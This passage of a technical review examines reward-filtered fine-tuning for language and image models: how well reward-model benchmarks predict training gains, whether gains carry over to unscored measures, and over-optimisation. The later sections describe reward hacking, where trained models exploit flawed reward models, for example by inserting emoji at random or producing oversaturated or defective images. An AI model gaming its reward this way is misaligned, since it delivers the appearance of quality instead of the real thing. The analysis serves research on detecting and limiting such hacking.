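
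Malik and colleagues then tested whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 also select better replies. They used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 replies to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and had each of 113 reward models choose the best one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the replies they chose. Most of the seven benchmarks measure task accuracy, so this is good evidence that a more accurate reward model selects better samples. However, the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, and a strong correlation over that range doesn't mean that RewardBench 2 can reliably rank the few best ones.

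The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to around 60 if they were built from the same family of models as the language model. Reward models built from a different starting model often gave little or no improvement, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to build a reward model from their own model, following the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of using the published reward model.

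Neither experiment tested reward-filtered fine-tuning itself. A single round is closer to the best-of-16 test, because the reward model only ranks samples from an unchanged model. In repeated rounds, the reward model must score replies from a model already changed by its earlier scores, as in PPO. The good correlation therefore probably applies better to one round than to the 10 to 18 that RAFT used. RAFT's reward model was also built from Open-LLaMA, an independent reproduction of LLaMA, and not from the same model as the one being fine-tuned.

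*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model. It reports that scores on its benchmark correlate better with best-of-K and PPO results than scores on other benchmarks do.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Both reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between replies. RRM-32B scored 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9, and they were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, while the average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

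Lai and colleagues attribute this to reward models making correct choices for bad reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model picks the more sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Among RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2, 36.7% had reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. During training, the language model can learn to produce the bullet points without the sympathy. This is the same problem as style bias, and a benchmark that checks only the final choice can't detect it. The explanation is plausible but rests mainly on two reward models. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them.

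### Tasks that the reward never scored

Malik and colleagues' PPO runs provide the strongest kind of evidence that gains carry over to other measures, since training on a reward learned from preferences raised average accuracy on nine separate tasks by about 6 points. This gain is somewhat overstated because they report the best checkpoint from several settings. The choice of reward model also mattered in *Nemotron-Cascade*, where accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, was about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion-parameter one. Coding results differed by less than 1%.

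The evidence on filtering comes from experiments that used a correctness check instead of a learned reward. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time, such as following precise instructions or answering general-knowledge questions. They measured accuracy on the other tasks, on maths problems and on two safety tests. In the simplest version, they sampled answers once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. Accuracy on the chosen task rose, but accuracy on the others fell much more than it did under GRPO for a similar gain.

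Repeating the rounds largely removed this side effect. When Chen and colleagues drew new samples from the current Qwen model before each epoch, as in RAFT, the model was at least as accurate as one trained on a stronger model's answers, with little or no loss on other tasks. Training on the stronger model's answers did far more damage, even though those answers had passed the same filter. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's general knowledge score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks.

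At best, then, repeated filtering preserved abilities that the filter didn't check, without noticeably improving them. A learned reward for general helpfulness covers more kinds of reply than a check on one task, so it could have wider benefits, but it could also do harm that a correctness check would not. Fresh samples don't guarantee that other abilities survive, as the decline in Llama 2's rhyming showed.

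## In images, do gains in the learned reward show up on other measures?

RAFT's image experiment raised both the aesthetic score used to select the pictures and the CLIP score, which was not used for selection. This is weak evidence that gains carry over to other measures, because both scores rely on the same type of network and the starting model was so poor at the task that almost any repair would have raised both. Later results on a better model are mixed. Training it on a score that predicts human preferences also raised other measures of visual appeal, but two measures of how well pictures match their prompts fell.

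### How the image scorers work

Most image scorers start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a vector u (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector v of the same length. Training brings the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and moves the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

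CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The CLIP score can in principle range from −1 to 1, but pictures from good generators typically score just under 0.3 with their prompts, so a difference of a few hundredths is large. Some papers multiply the score by 100.

The aesthetic predictor scores an image using only its CLIP vector, not the prompt, so a picture of a frog gets the same score whether the user asked for a frog or an airplane. In the common version from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, a small network converts this vector into a rating. According to *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), the network learned from more than 400,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

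PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) still compare a picture vector with a prompt vector, but they use versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. According to Clark and colleagues, people chose between two pictures that diffusion models had generated for the same prompt. ImageReward was trained on similar comparisons but starts from BLIP, a different network for pictures and text. VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about pictures. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

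| Scorer | Starting network | Main training signal | Uses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | Captions | Yes |
| Aesthetic score | CLIP | Ratings of single pictures | No |
| PickScore | A larger, open version of CLIP | Choices between generated pictures | Yes |
| HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | The same open version of CLIP | Choices between generated pictures | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Comparisons of generated pictures | Yes |
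| VQAScore (usual version) | CLIP's picture network and a language model | Questions and answers about pictures | Yes |

Agreement between two of these scorers means less if they share a starting network or a type of training data. If the smeared face in the invented green-dog example barely changes CLIP's picture vector, neither the aesthetic predictor nor the CLIP score can detect it. PickScore and ImageReward started from different networks, but both could learn to reward strong colours if the people who compared pictures for their training data tended to choose the more colourful one.

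Two other measures are closer to verifiers. GenEval uses prompts that specify objects and their number, colours and positions, and an object detector checks whether the picture contains them. In OCR (optical character recognition) tests, the prompt specifies words that should appear in the picture, and a program reads the picture's text and compares it with those words. Both measures use learned networks that make mistakes, and GenEval uses CLIP to identify colours. But neither was trained to predict which pictures people find attractive, so they are a better check on a preference score than another preference score would be.

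### RAFT's two scores

Dong and colleagues used the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as prompts. On these prompts, the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 256 × 256 rose from 4.63 to 6.14, and its CLIP score (multiplied by 100) rose from 23.4 to 27.3.

The rise in the CLIP score is an improvement in something the aesthetic predictor didn't measure. The predictor ignores the prompt, so it can't directly favour pictures of the right object.

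The sample pictures suggest why both scores rose. Random outputs of the original model at this resolution include completely black squares, which Dong and colleagues label as failures. A black square is neither attractive nor recognisable as a frog, so replacing it with almost any normal picture would raise both scores. Replacing it with an ordinary picture in which the object is blurred or cut off would have much the same effect.

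Dong and colleagues chose tasks with this kind of room for improvement. In an early version of the paper, they wrote that RAFT needs a task on which the generator can produce at least one satisfactory sample after several attempts, and that both their image tasks met this condition. The experiment therefore shows that selection can make a model do reliably what it already does occasionally. It is much weaker evidence about whether selection can improve a model that already works well.

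They also tested the model on the labels of CIFAR-100, which it had not seen in training. This test can show whether the repair extends to new subjects, but it uses the same two scorers. Anil and colleagues likewise used only VQAScore when they tested GRAFT on new prompts.

The only evidence for the second task, at 512 × 512, is example pictures. For the prompt "monet style cat", the cat is usually missing before training and present afterwards. This improvement is easy to see, but the examples don't show whether the pictures got worse in other ways.

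An aesthetic score of 6.14 is also far below the highest a model can reach. Clark and colleagues report 7.4 for DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 50,000 scored images. The best method in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* reached 8.17 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the paper's results table includes no other measure. RAFT's CLIP score rose while training was still removing obvious failures, so we can't assume it would have kept rising as the aesthetic score approached 8.

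### How much selection raises a second score

The effect of selection on a measure it doesn't use depends on the correlation between that measure and the reward. Let r be the reward and s the other measure, and suppose that for one prompt their values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. We can then split s into a part proportional to r and a remainder unrelated to r. Ranking by r raises the first part and leaves the remainder alone, so the average gain in s is

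gain in s = ρ · σ_s · m_K

where σ_s is the standard deviation of s, and m_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 20, the strength of selection in RAFT's image experiments, m_K is 1.87. With ρ = 0.3, the selected pictures are 1.87 standard deviations better on the reward and 0.56 better on the other measure. With ρ = −0.2, they are 0.37 standard deviations worse on the other measure.

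The relevant correlation is between the learned reward and the other measure, across pictures that the current model generates for the same prompt. It can change during training, partly because of failures.

Suppose that 30% of a model's pictures are failures, which score on average 2 points lower than the rest on each of two scales, A and B. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. Across all the pictures, the correlation between A and B is then 0.46, because failures score lower on both scales. If a developer keeps the picture with the highest A score out of every 20, almost none of the selected pictures are failures, and the average B score rises by 0.6 points. Once the model has stopped producing failures, the correlation is zero, so further rounds keep raising A but not B.

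RAFT's results could have come from such a process, or from scorers that agree about normal pictures as well as failures, and the two published averages aren't enough to tell which. To find out, one would need to start from a model that rarely fails, or remove the failures and score the remaining pictures.

### Training on one score and measuring eight

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a much more informative comparison in *DiffusionNFT*, evaluating several models on eight measures, including some that had not served as rewards. All the trained models started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, and produced images at 512 × 512 pixels.

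Three of the models came from Flow-GRPO, each trained on a single reward (GenEval, OCR or PickScore). Zheng and colleagues trained the fourth on five rewards using their own method, DiffusionNFT, which learns from both high-scoring and low-scoring pictures. None of the four was trained with reward-filtered fine-tuning, so the results show how the scorers relate to one another under strong training rather than what filtering would achieve.

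The table shows how much each training run changed the scores relative to the original model with guidance. For scale, the second column gives that model's scores, and the third shows how much guidance alone had added. An asterisk marks a measure used as a reward.

| Measure | Guided model | Effect of guidance | Trained on GenEval | Trained on OCR | Trained on PickScore | DiffusionNFT, five rewards |
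|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | +0.39 | +0.32* | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.31* |
| OCR | 0.59 | +0.47 | +0.07 | +0.33* | +0.09 | +0.32* |
| PickScore | 22.34 | +1.83 | +0.17 | +0.07 | +1.16* | +1.46* |
| CLIP score | 0.285 | +0.048 | +0.008 | +0.005 | −0.005 | +0.008* |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | +0.075 | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.037 | +0.052* |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | +0.23 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.54 | +0.65 |
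| ImageReward | 0.85 | +1.43 | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.64 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | +1.01 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.34 | +0.46 |

UnifiedReward is a larger vision-language model trained to rate images. GenEval and OCR use their own test prompts, while the other six scores come from DrawBench, a general prompt set.

Training on PickScore also raised HPSv2.1, the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. It raised the aesthetic score more than twice as much as guidance had, even though that score wasn't used as a reward. HPSv2.1 and PickScore started from the same network and learned from the same type of human choice, so they were likely to agree anyway. The rise in ImageReward is better evidence that the gains carry over, because ImageReward started from a different network, BLIP, though it too learned from comparisons of generated pictures.

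GenEval, however, fell from 0.63 to 0.54, about the same as SDXL, an older model that scored 0.55 in the same evaluation. The CLIP score also fell slightly. Although PickScore takes the prompt into account, training on it raised a score that ignores the prompt and lowered two that measure how well the image matches the prompt. Most likely, making pictures more attractive was an easier way to raise PickScore than following instructions about objects more exactly.

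Text in the pictures was an exception. The OCR score rose from 0.59 to 0.68 even though it was not used as a reward, perhaps because people comparing pictures notice garbled lettering and choose the picture without it.

Training on the two checks, GenEval and OCR, had narrower effects. The model trained on GenEval gained 0.32 on GenEval and also improved on ImageReward and UnifiedReward, but its aesthetic and HPSv2.1 scores hardly changed. Training on OCR raised the OCR score by a similar amount and barely changed most other measures. A model can therefore learn to follow precise instructions without much change in these measures of appearance, whereas training for general preference made it somewhat less precise.

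The size of the gain also depends on which scorer measures it. PickScore and ImageReward were both trained on human comparisons with a pairwise loss, so the Bradley–Terry formula roughly converts differences in their scores into preference probabilities. The model trained on PickScore gains 1.16 over the guided model on PickScore, which corresponds to a 76% chance that a person would prefer its picture. Its gain of 0.44 on ImageReward corresponds to 61%. Part of the gap may come from differences in how confident the two scorers are, but we would also expect a gap if training had partly exploited PickScore's errors.

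Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error, so changes of a few thousandths in the CLIP score or HPSv2.1 may be noise. The fall in GenEval and the rise in the aesthetic score are much larger, but each comes from a single trained model.

### Why failures make the scorers seem to agree

Guidance raised all eight measures. Without it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generates poor images, scoring 0.24 on GenEval and −0.58 on ImageReward. The measures therefore all reflect a large, general improvement, although their results were mixed when an already competent model was trained on PickScore.

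The same data allow a rough check of whether the two scores that RAFT reported are related. Zheng and colleagues evaluated five guided or trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and three other generators: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Across these eight models, the correlation between the aesthetic score and the CLIP score is −0.09. Adding the unguided model, which is very poor, raises the correlation to 0.49 and makes two almost unrelated measures look moderately related.

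This evidence is limited because it compares averages across nine models rather than pictures for one prompt, and six of the nine are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Still, it supports the suspicion about RAFT's result. RAFT raised the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) by 3.9 points, nearly as much as the 4.8 points that guidance added here, and from a similar starting score, 23.4 compared with the unguided model's 23.7. The prompts differ, and the CLIP versions may too, but both changes look like they fixed a model that was working badly.

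Some pairs of scores are strongly correlated across the eight competent models. PickScore has a correlation of 0.93 with HPSv2.1 and 0.90 with the aesthetic score. But even these pairs can rank two models differently. FLUX.1-dev scored higher than the guided Medium model on PickScore, the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, but lower on HPSv2.1.

Starting from an unguided model also makes the gain look larger. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. Most users would run the original model with guidance, which scores 0.63. The gain over that score is 0.35, which is still large but less than half of the 0.74 gain over the unguided model. The trained model no longer needs guidance, so each picture takes about half as much computation.

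### Selecting on several scores

The conflict between PickScore and GenEval can be avoided. Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on five rewards, scored higher than the original model with guidance on all eight measures. It nearly matched the Flow-GRPO models specialised for GenEval (0.94 against 0.95) and OCR (0.91 against 0.92), and it beat the one specialised for PickScore on that reward. They trained it first on PickScore, the CLIP score and HPSv2.1, then on GenEval and OCR, because the two groups of rewards need different prompts.

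The remaining measures, the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, were not used as rewards in training, and all three improved. The aesthetic score is the least independent of the training rewards because it is based on CLIP, as are three of those rewards. The gains of 0.64 on ImageReward and 0.46 on UnifiedReward are stronger evidence that the improvement extends to other measures. Both gains are larger than those from training on PickScore alone, but the training methods also differed, so the extra rewards may not be the reason.

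A developer who filters pictures could also combine scores, and the formula for a second measure shows why this can help. Put two scores on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and rank the pictures by their sum. If the two have correlation ρ, the average gain on each is

m_K · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

With K = 20 and unrelated scores, the selected pictures gain 1.32 standard deviations on each score, compared with 1.87 on one and nothing on the other when the developer ranks by a single score. With ρ = −0.2, the gain is still 1.18 on each. Selection can therefore improve two mildly conflicting qualities at once, as long as the starting model sometimes produces pictures that are good in both respects. Each score gains less than it would if the developer selected on that score alone.

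A score that is added to the reward also stops being independent evidence. After Zheng and colleagues trained on GenEval, a high GenEval score showed that training had succeeded, but it was no longer an outside check on the pictures. A developer who puts every available scorer into the reward has only human judgement left for evaluation.

### What the automated scores leave out

Dong and colleagues had seven people compare text replies from different models, but they report no such comparison for images. Zheng and colleagues' eight measures don't include direct human judgement either, although several of the scorers were trained on human judgements. The evidence for images is therefore weaker than for text on the most important question, which is whether people would prefer the fine-tuned model's images to the starting model's.

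People might also object to defects that none of the eight measures covers. In 2026, *ConsistentRFT* introduced a separate evaluator for two such defects, excessive fine detail and content that looks wrong to a viewer. Its training method reduced low-level artefacts by 49% and high-level visual errors by 38% on FLUX.1-dev. It also improved the model's performance on prompts or tasks outside the training domain.

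## What goes wrong when the reward model is an imperfect proxy, and what limits the damage?

A reward model's predictions of what people prefer are sometimes wrong, so some of the highest-scoring samples are good and others are overrated. The model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a better measure of quality, the gold reward. With mild selection, the kept samples are usually still better than average. With stronger selection, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation. Dong and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with RAFT. The most precise measurements come from best-of-K at inference and from reinforcement learning, and the image studies discussed below did not use filtering.

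### Quality plus independent error

Suppose an output's proxy reward is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 8 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-8 raises the proxy by 2.01. Quality and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of the gain. True quality rises by 1.01, compared with 1.42 if the developer could rank outputs by quality directly.

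Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. The share of the proxy gain that is real equals

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has a standard deviation of 2, one fifth of the gain in the proxy is a gain in quality. Best-of-8 then raises the proxy by 3.18 and quality by only 0.64. The proxy gain is larger with the worse reward model because its scores are more spread out.

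Over-optimisation never occurs in this example. Quality rises more slowly than the proxy, but a larger K always raises both, and choosing the best of 32 samples improves quality by 1.46. If the gold reward falls in practice, the errors must differ from those in this example.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result depends on how often very large errors occur. Let φ be the normal density of quality and g the density of the error. Among outputs with proxy score t, the density of quality x is proportional to

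φ(x) · g(t − x)

An output can reach a high t through high quality, a large error or some of each, and this product gives the weight of each possibility. When t is large, the result is different for each of three kinds of error.

| Tail of the error | Average quality at proxy score t | As K grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | t / 2 | Quality keeps rising |
| Exponential with scale s, density proportional to e^(−z/s) | 1 / s | Quality levels off |
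| Power law, density proportional to 1/zᵃ | about a / t | Quality returns to the average |

With exponential errors, g(t − x) is proportional to e^(x/s) for a fixed t, so the average quality shifts to 1/s however high the proxy score is. With power-law errors, g(t − x) barely changes with x once t is large, so a high score is almost no evidence of quality.

For example, if the error follows Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (a = 4), the best of a million samples typically has a proxy score above 100, but its average quality is less than 0.04 above the mean, compared with 3.4 for normal errors. Most errors are still small in the heavy-tailed case, so average quality rises with K at first, then falls back towards the mean.

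It can also fall below that level if the outputs that the reward model overrates are worse than average. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that such outputs exist because a reward model compresses many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore get the same score, and training then tends to favour whichever is easier to produce.

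### The over-optimisation laws

Measuring the gold reward at many levels of optimisation would require many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-K or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

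The gold reward followed a different curve for each method as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-K, d depends only on K. The curves' coefficients, α and β, depend on the proxy.

| | Best-of-K | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − β·d) | d(α − β·ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is back to zero | α / β | e^(α/β) |
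| KL at that point, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-K curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero only at about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-K law using data up to K = 1,000, then tested its prediction up to K = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning can't hold at very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite at d = 0.

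The coefficient α describes the initial gain. Gao and colleagues relate it to errors like those in the first example, which reduce the benefit of selection but never reverse it. They attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

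Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data gave a much better result, while training for four epochs instead of one made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

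Reinforcement learning covered a much larger KL distance than best-of-K for the same effect, so a safe distance for one method doesn't apply to the other. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared gold reward with proxy reward. RAFT has features of both, since each round applies best-of-K to a model that earlier rounds have changed. Gao and colleagues did not test repeated filtering, so it is unclear which method's law fits it better.

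### Later tests of the laws

The gold model in these experiments is also a language model with a reward head, and a similar network may learn its preferences more easily than people's. The decline isn't limited to synthetic rewards. In Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the share of correct answers began to fall beyond about 400 samples per problem.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning law to methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-K law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The data therefore confirm the rise and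 fall but don't show which formula is correct.

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only from M comparisons. The gain is then at most

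σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain because the model can only move so far, as in Mroueh's bound. The second limits it because M comparisons can identify only so many good answers.

They tested the second limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy found the K up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. The difference between the first two is too small to matter, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies. Under either fit, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns.

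The theory also suggests that a developer who doubles K should roughly double the number of comparisons. The useful KL divergence grows by about ln 2 with each doubling of M, and the divergence of best-of-K grows by the same amount with each doubling of K. The theory doesn't give the right K for a particular dataset because p is unknown. The experiments included no human labels and no training of the language model.

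### RAFT's own test

Dong and colleagues tested directly for over-optimisation. They trained two small proxy reward models, one from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and one from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and used the reward model based on Open-LLaMA-3B as the gold model. They then ran PPO and RAFT (K = 16) against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

With both RAFT and PPO, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO with the GPT-2 proxy, but its gold reward then dropped significantly. With the GPT-Neo proxy, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and the decline was much smaller. Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to closer agreement between this proxy and the gold model. They plotted rescaled rewards, so their curves don't show how large the declines were in the original units.

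This is the most direct evidence that reward-filtered fine-tuning can over-optimise a learned reward. But the gold model was the reward model from RAFT's main experiments, which ranked the preferred reply higher in only about 75% of validation pairs. The test shows that fine-tuning on samples selected by a weak reward model eventually lowers their scores under a stronger one. It can't show whether people's opinion of the replies would have fallen at the same point, or when RAFT begins to exploit the stronger model.

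### What ranking protects against

RAFT uses only the order of the scores for each prompt, which makes some errors harmless. Suppose the reward model replaces the correct score r(x, y) with

a(x) + b(x) · r(x, y), where b(x) > 0

The offset a(x) and the scale b(x) can differ between prompts, but they are the same for all answers to a given prompt x, so they don't change the order of those answers. PPO, by contrast, uses the size of the reward, so developers often have to recentre, clip or normalise it.

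Dong and colleagues tested the effect of reward errors by adding random noise in three ways. They added standard normal noise to every score, noise with a shared offset to all replies for a random 20% of prompts, or noise with a separate offset to each of a random 20% of individual replies. The offsets ranged from −0.75 to 1. RAFT with K = 32 trained almost as well as without noise, whereas PPO learned much more slowly and reached a lower true reward.

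The noise was smaller than the differences between replies. The best of 8 replies from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. If the rewards for a single prompt are roughly normal, these averages imply a standard deviation of about 1.5. Standard normal noise would then reduce the true gain from selecting the best of 32 from about 3.0 points to 2.5, so RAFT would still train on replies far better than average.

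The language model also can't learn to exploit random noise in the reward model's scores, because the noise is unrelated to the text. Ranking gives little protection against a consistent preference for a bad feature, which the model can learn to exploit. In the invented example about stale bread, a bonus of 1.5 points for an emoji would be enough to make the second-best answer the training example.

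In an early version of Dong and colleagues' experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured replies containing emoji and the "#" symbol, and the language model soon began inserting both at random positions. The researchers noticed because the diversity of the selected replies dropped quickly. They then cleaned or removed the affected replies before fine-tuning.

Selection can spread a rare flaw quickly. Suppose 1% of replies have a feature that the reward model overrates so much that any reply with it scores higher than any reply without it. If the highest-scoring of 8 samples is selected, it has the feature whenever at least one sample does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected replies perfectly, the share rises to 47% after a second round and 99.4% after a third. Ranking limits the damage in one respect, since a bonus of 100 points has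 no more effect on selection than one just large enough to rank first. But the feature still becomes more common each round, whether or not it improves the replies.

### Reward hacking in images

The best evidence for images comes from other training methods. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token instead of by diffusion. They trained it separately on three rewards:

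- HPS, which predicts human preference
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the picture contains the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt

They also trained it on HPS and GDino together.

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but lowered GDino and ORM. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently with any of the rewards. With every reward, some pictures had structural defects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

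The reward models often failed to penalise these defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with visible artefacts and one without. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The aesthetic score did so in only 42%, which is worse than chance. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward was the best of the existing scorers, at 68% if ties count as half.

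Training made the pictures less realistic overall for some sizes of starting model but not for others. GPT-4o rated the results on WISE, a test of general knowledge in image generation.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Match to prompt, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
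| GDino | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.442 | 0.598 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.676 |

Every reward made the smaller model's pictures more realistic, but HPS and GDino each made the larger model's pictures less realistic. As in RAFT's image experiment, a weak model can improve even under a flawed reward, so the reward looks safer than it would be for a better model.

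Training that follows the reward's gradient produces similar results. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP, another measure of human preference, by 4.4%. The CLIP score also predicts people's preferences poorly, identifying the favoured image in only 60% of pairs, compared with 73% for HPS and 88% for HP.

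*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a less clear case, an image model from Apple. Fine-tuning it with gradients from HPSv2 raised its PickScore, GenEval and aesthetic scores, but worsened its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from a reference set) from 22.5 to 32.2. The paper attributes this to a change in the kind of picture the model produces and calls FID less reliable after fine-tuning. People may well prefer pictures that look less like the reference set, so a worse FID doesn't prove that the model exploited the reward.

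None of these studies used filtering, so we have to infer its effect on artefacts. A filter that ranks pictures by HPS would probably remove few of the defects Hong and colleagues found, and ranking by the aesthetic score could make some of them more common. However, a single round of filtering should be less prone to bizarre results than reward gradients, because it trains only on pictures the model already generates. Repeated rounds remove much of that protection, as the emoji calculation shows.

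### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to stop training before the gold reward falls. In Ba and colleagues' results, the CLIP score rose by 3.4% in the first 200 steps, while both preference measures fell by less than 0.1%. The next 200 steps raised the CLIP score by a similar amount but accounted for almost all of the decline in the preference measures.

The stopping point doesn't need to be exact. Under the best-of-K law, going 20% beyond the best d loses only 4% of the peak gain in gold reward, though going to twice the best d loses all of it.

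The proxy reward doesn't show where the gold reward peaks. Dong and colleagues found that the gold reward typically began to drop when the proxy reward levelled off or rose more slowly, and they recommend stopping early. But in their main experiments, they treated a run as finished only after the reward had stayed level for three rounds. By their own findings, a developer who follows that rule could keep training after the gold reward has started to fall. A safer rule needs a measure not used to select samples, such as regular human comparisons or a stronger reward model.

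Averages can also hide damage to individual outputs, so Ba and colleagues count how often a picture improves on every reward. Their own method, which was designed to balance several rewards, improved 48% of pictures on every reward when there were two rewards, but only 17% when there were four.

### The KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It slowed the model's divergence from its starting point, but at a given KL divergence it raised only the proxy reward and left the gold reward unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

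Dong and colleagues did not measure gold reward in their RAFT runs with a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty prevented any exploitation.

A harmful change can also have a small KL divergence. If a flaw spreads from 1% of replies to 50% and nothing else changes, the divergence is only 1.6 nats, less than one round of best-of-32 can produce. Each flawed reply becomes 50 times more probable, so a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 subtracts about 0.4 points from its score, which wouldn't offset a 1.5-point bonus for emoji.

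### Combining several rewards

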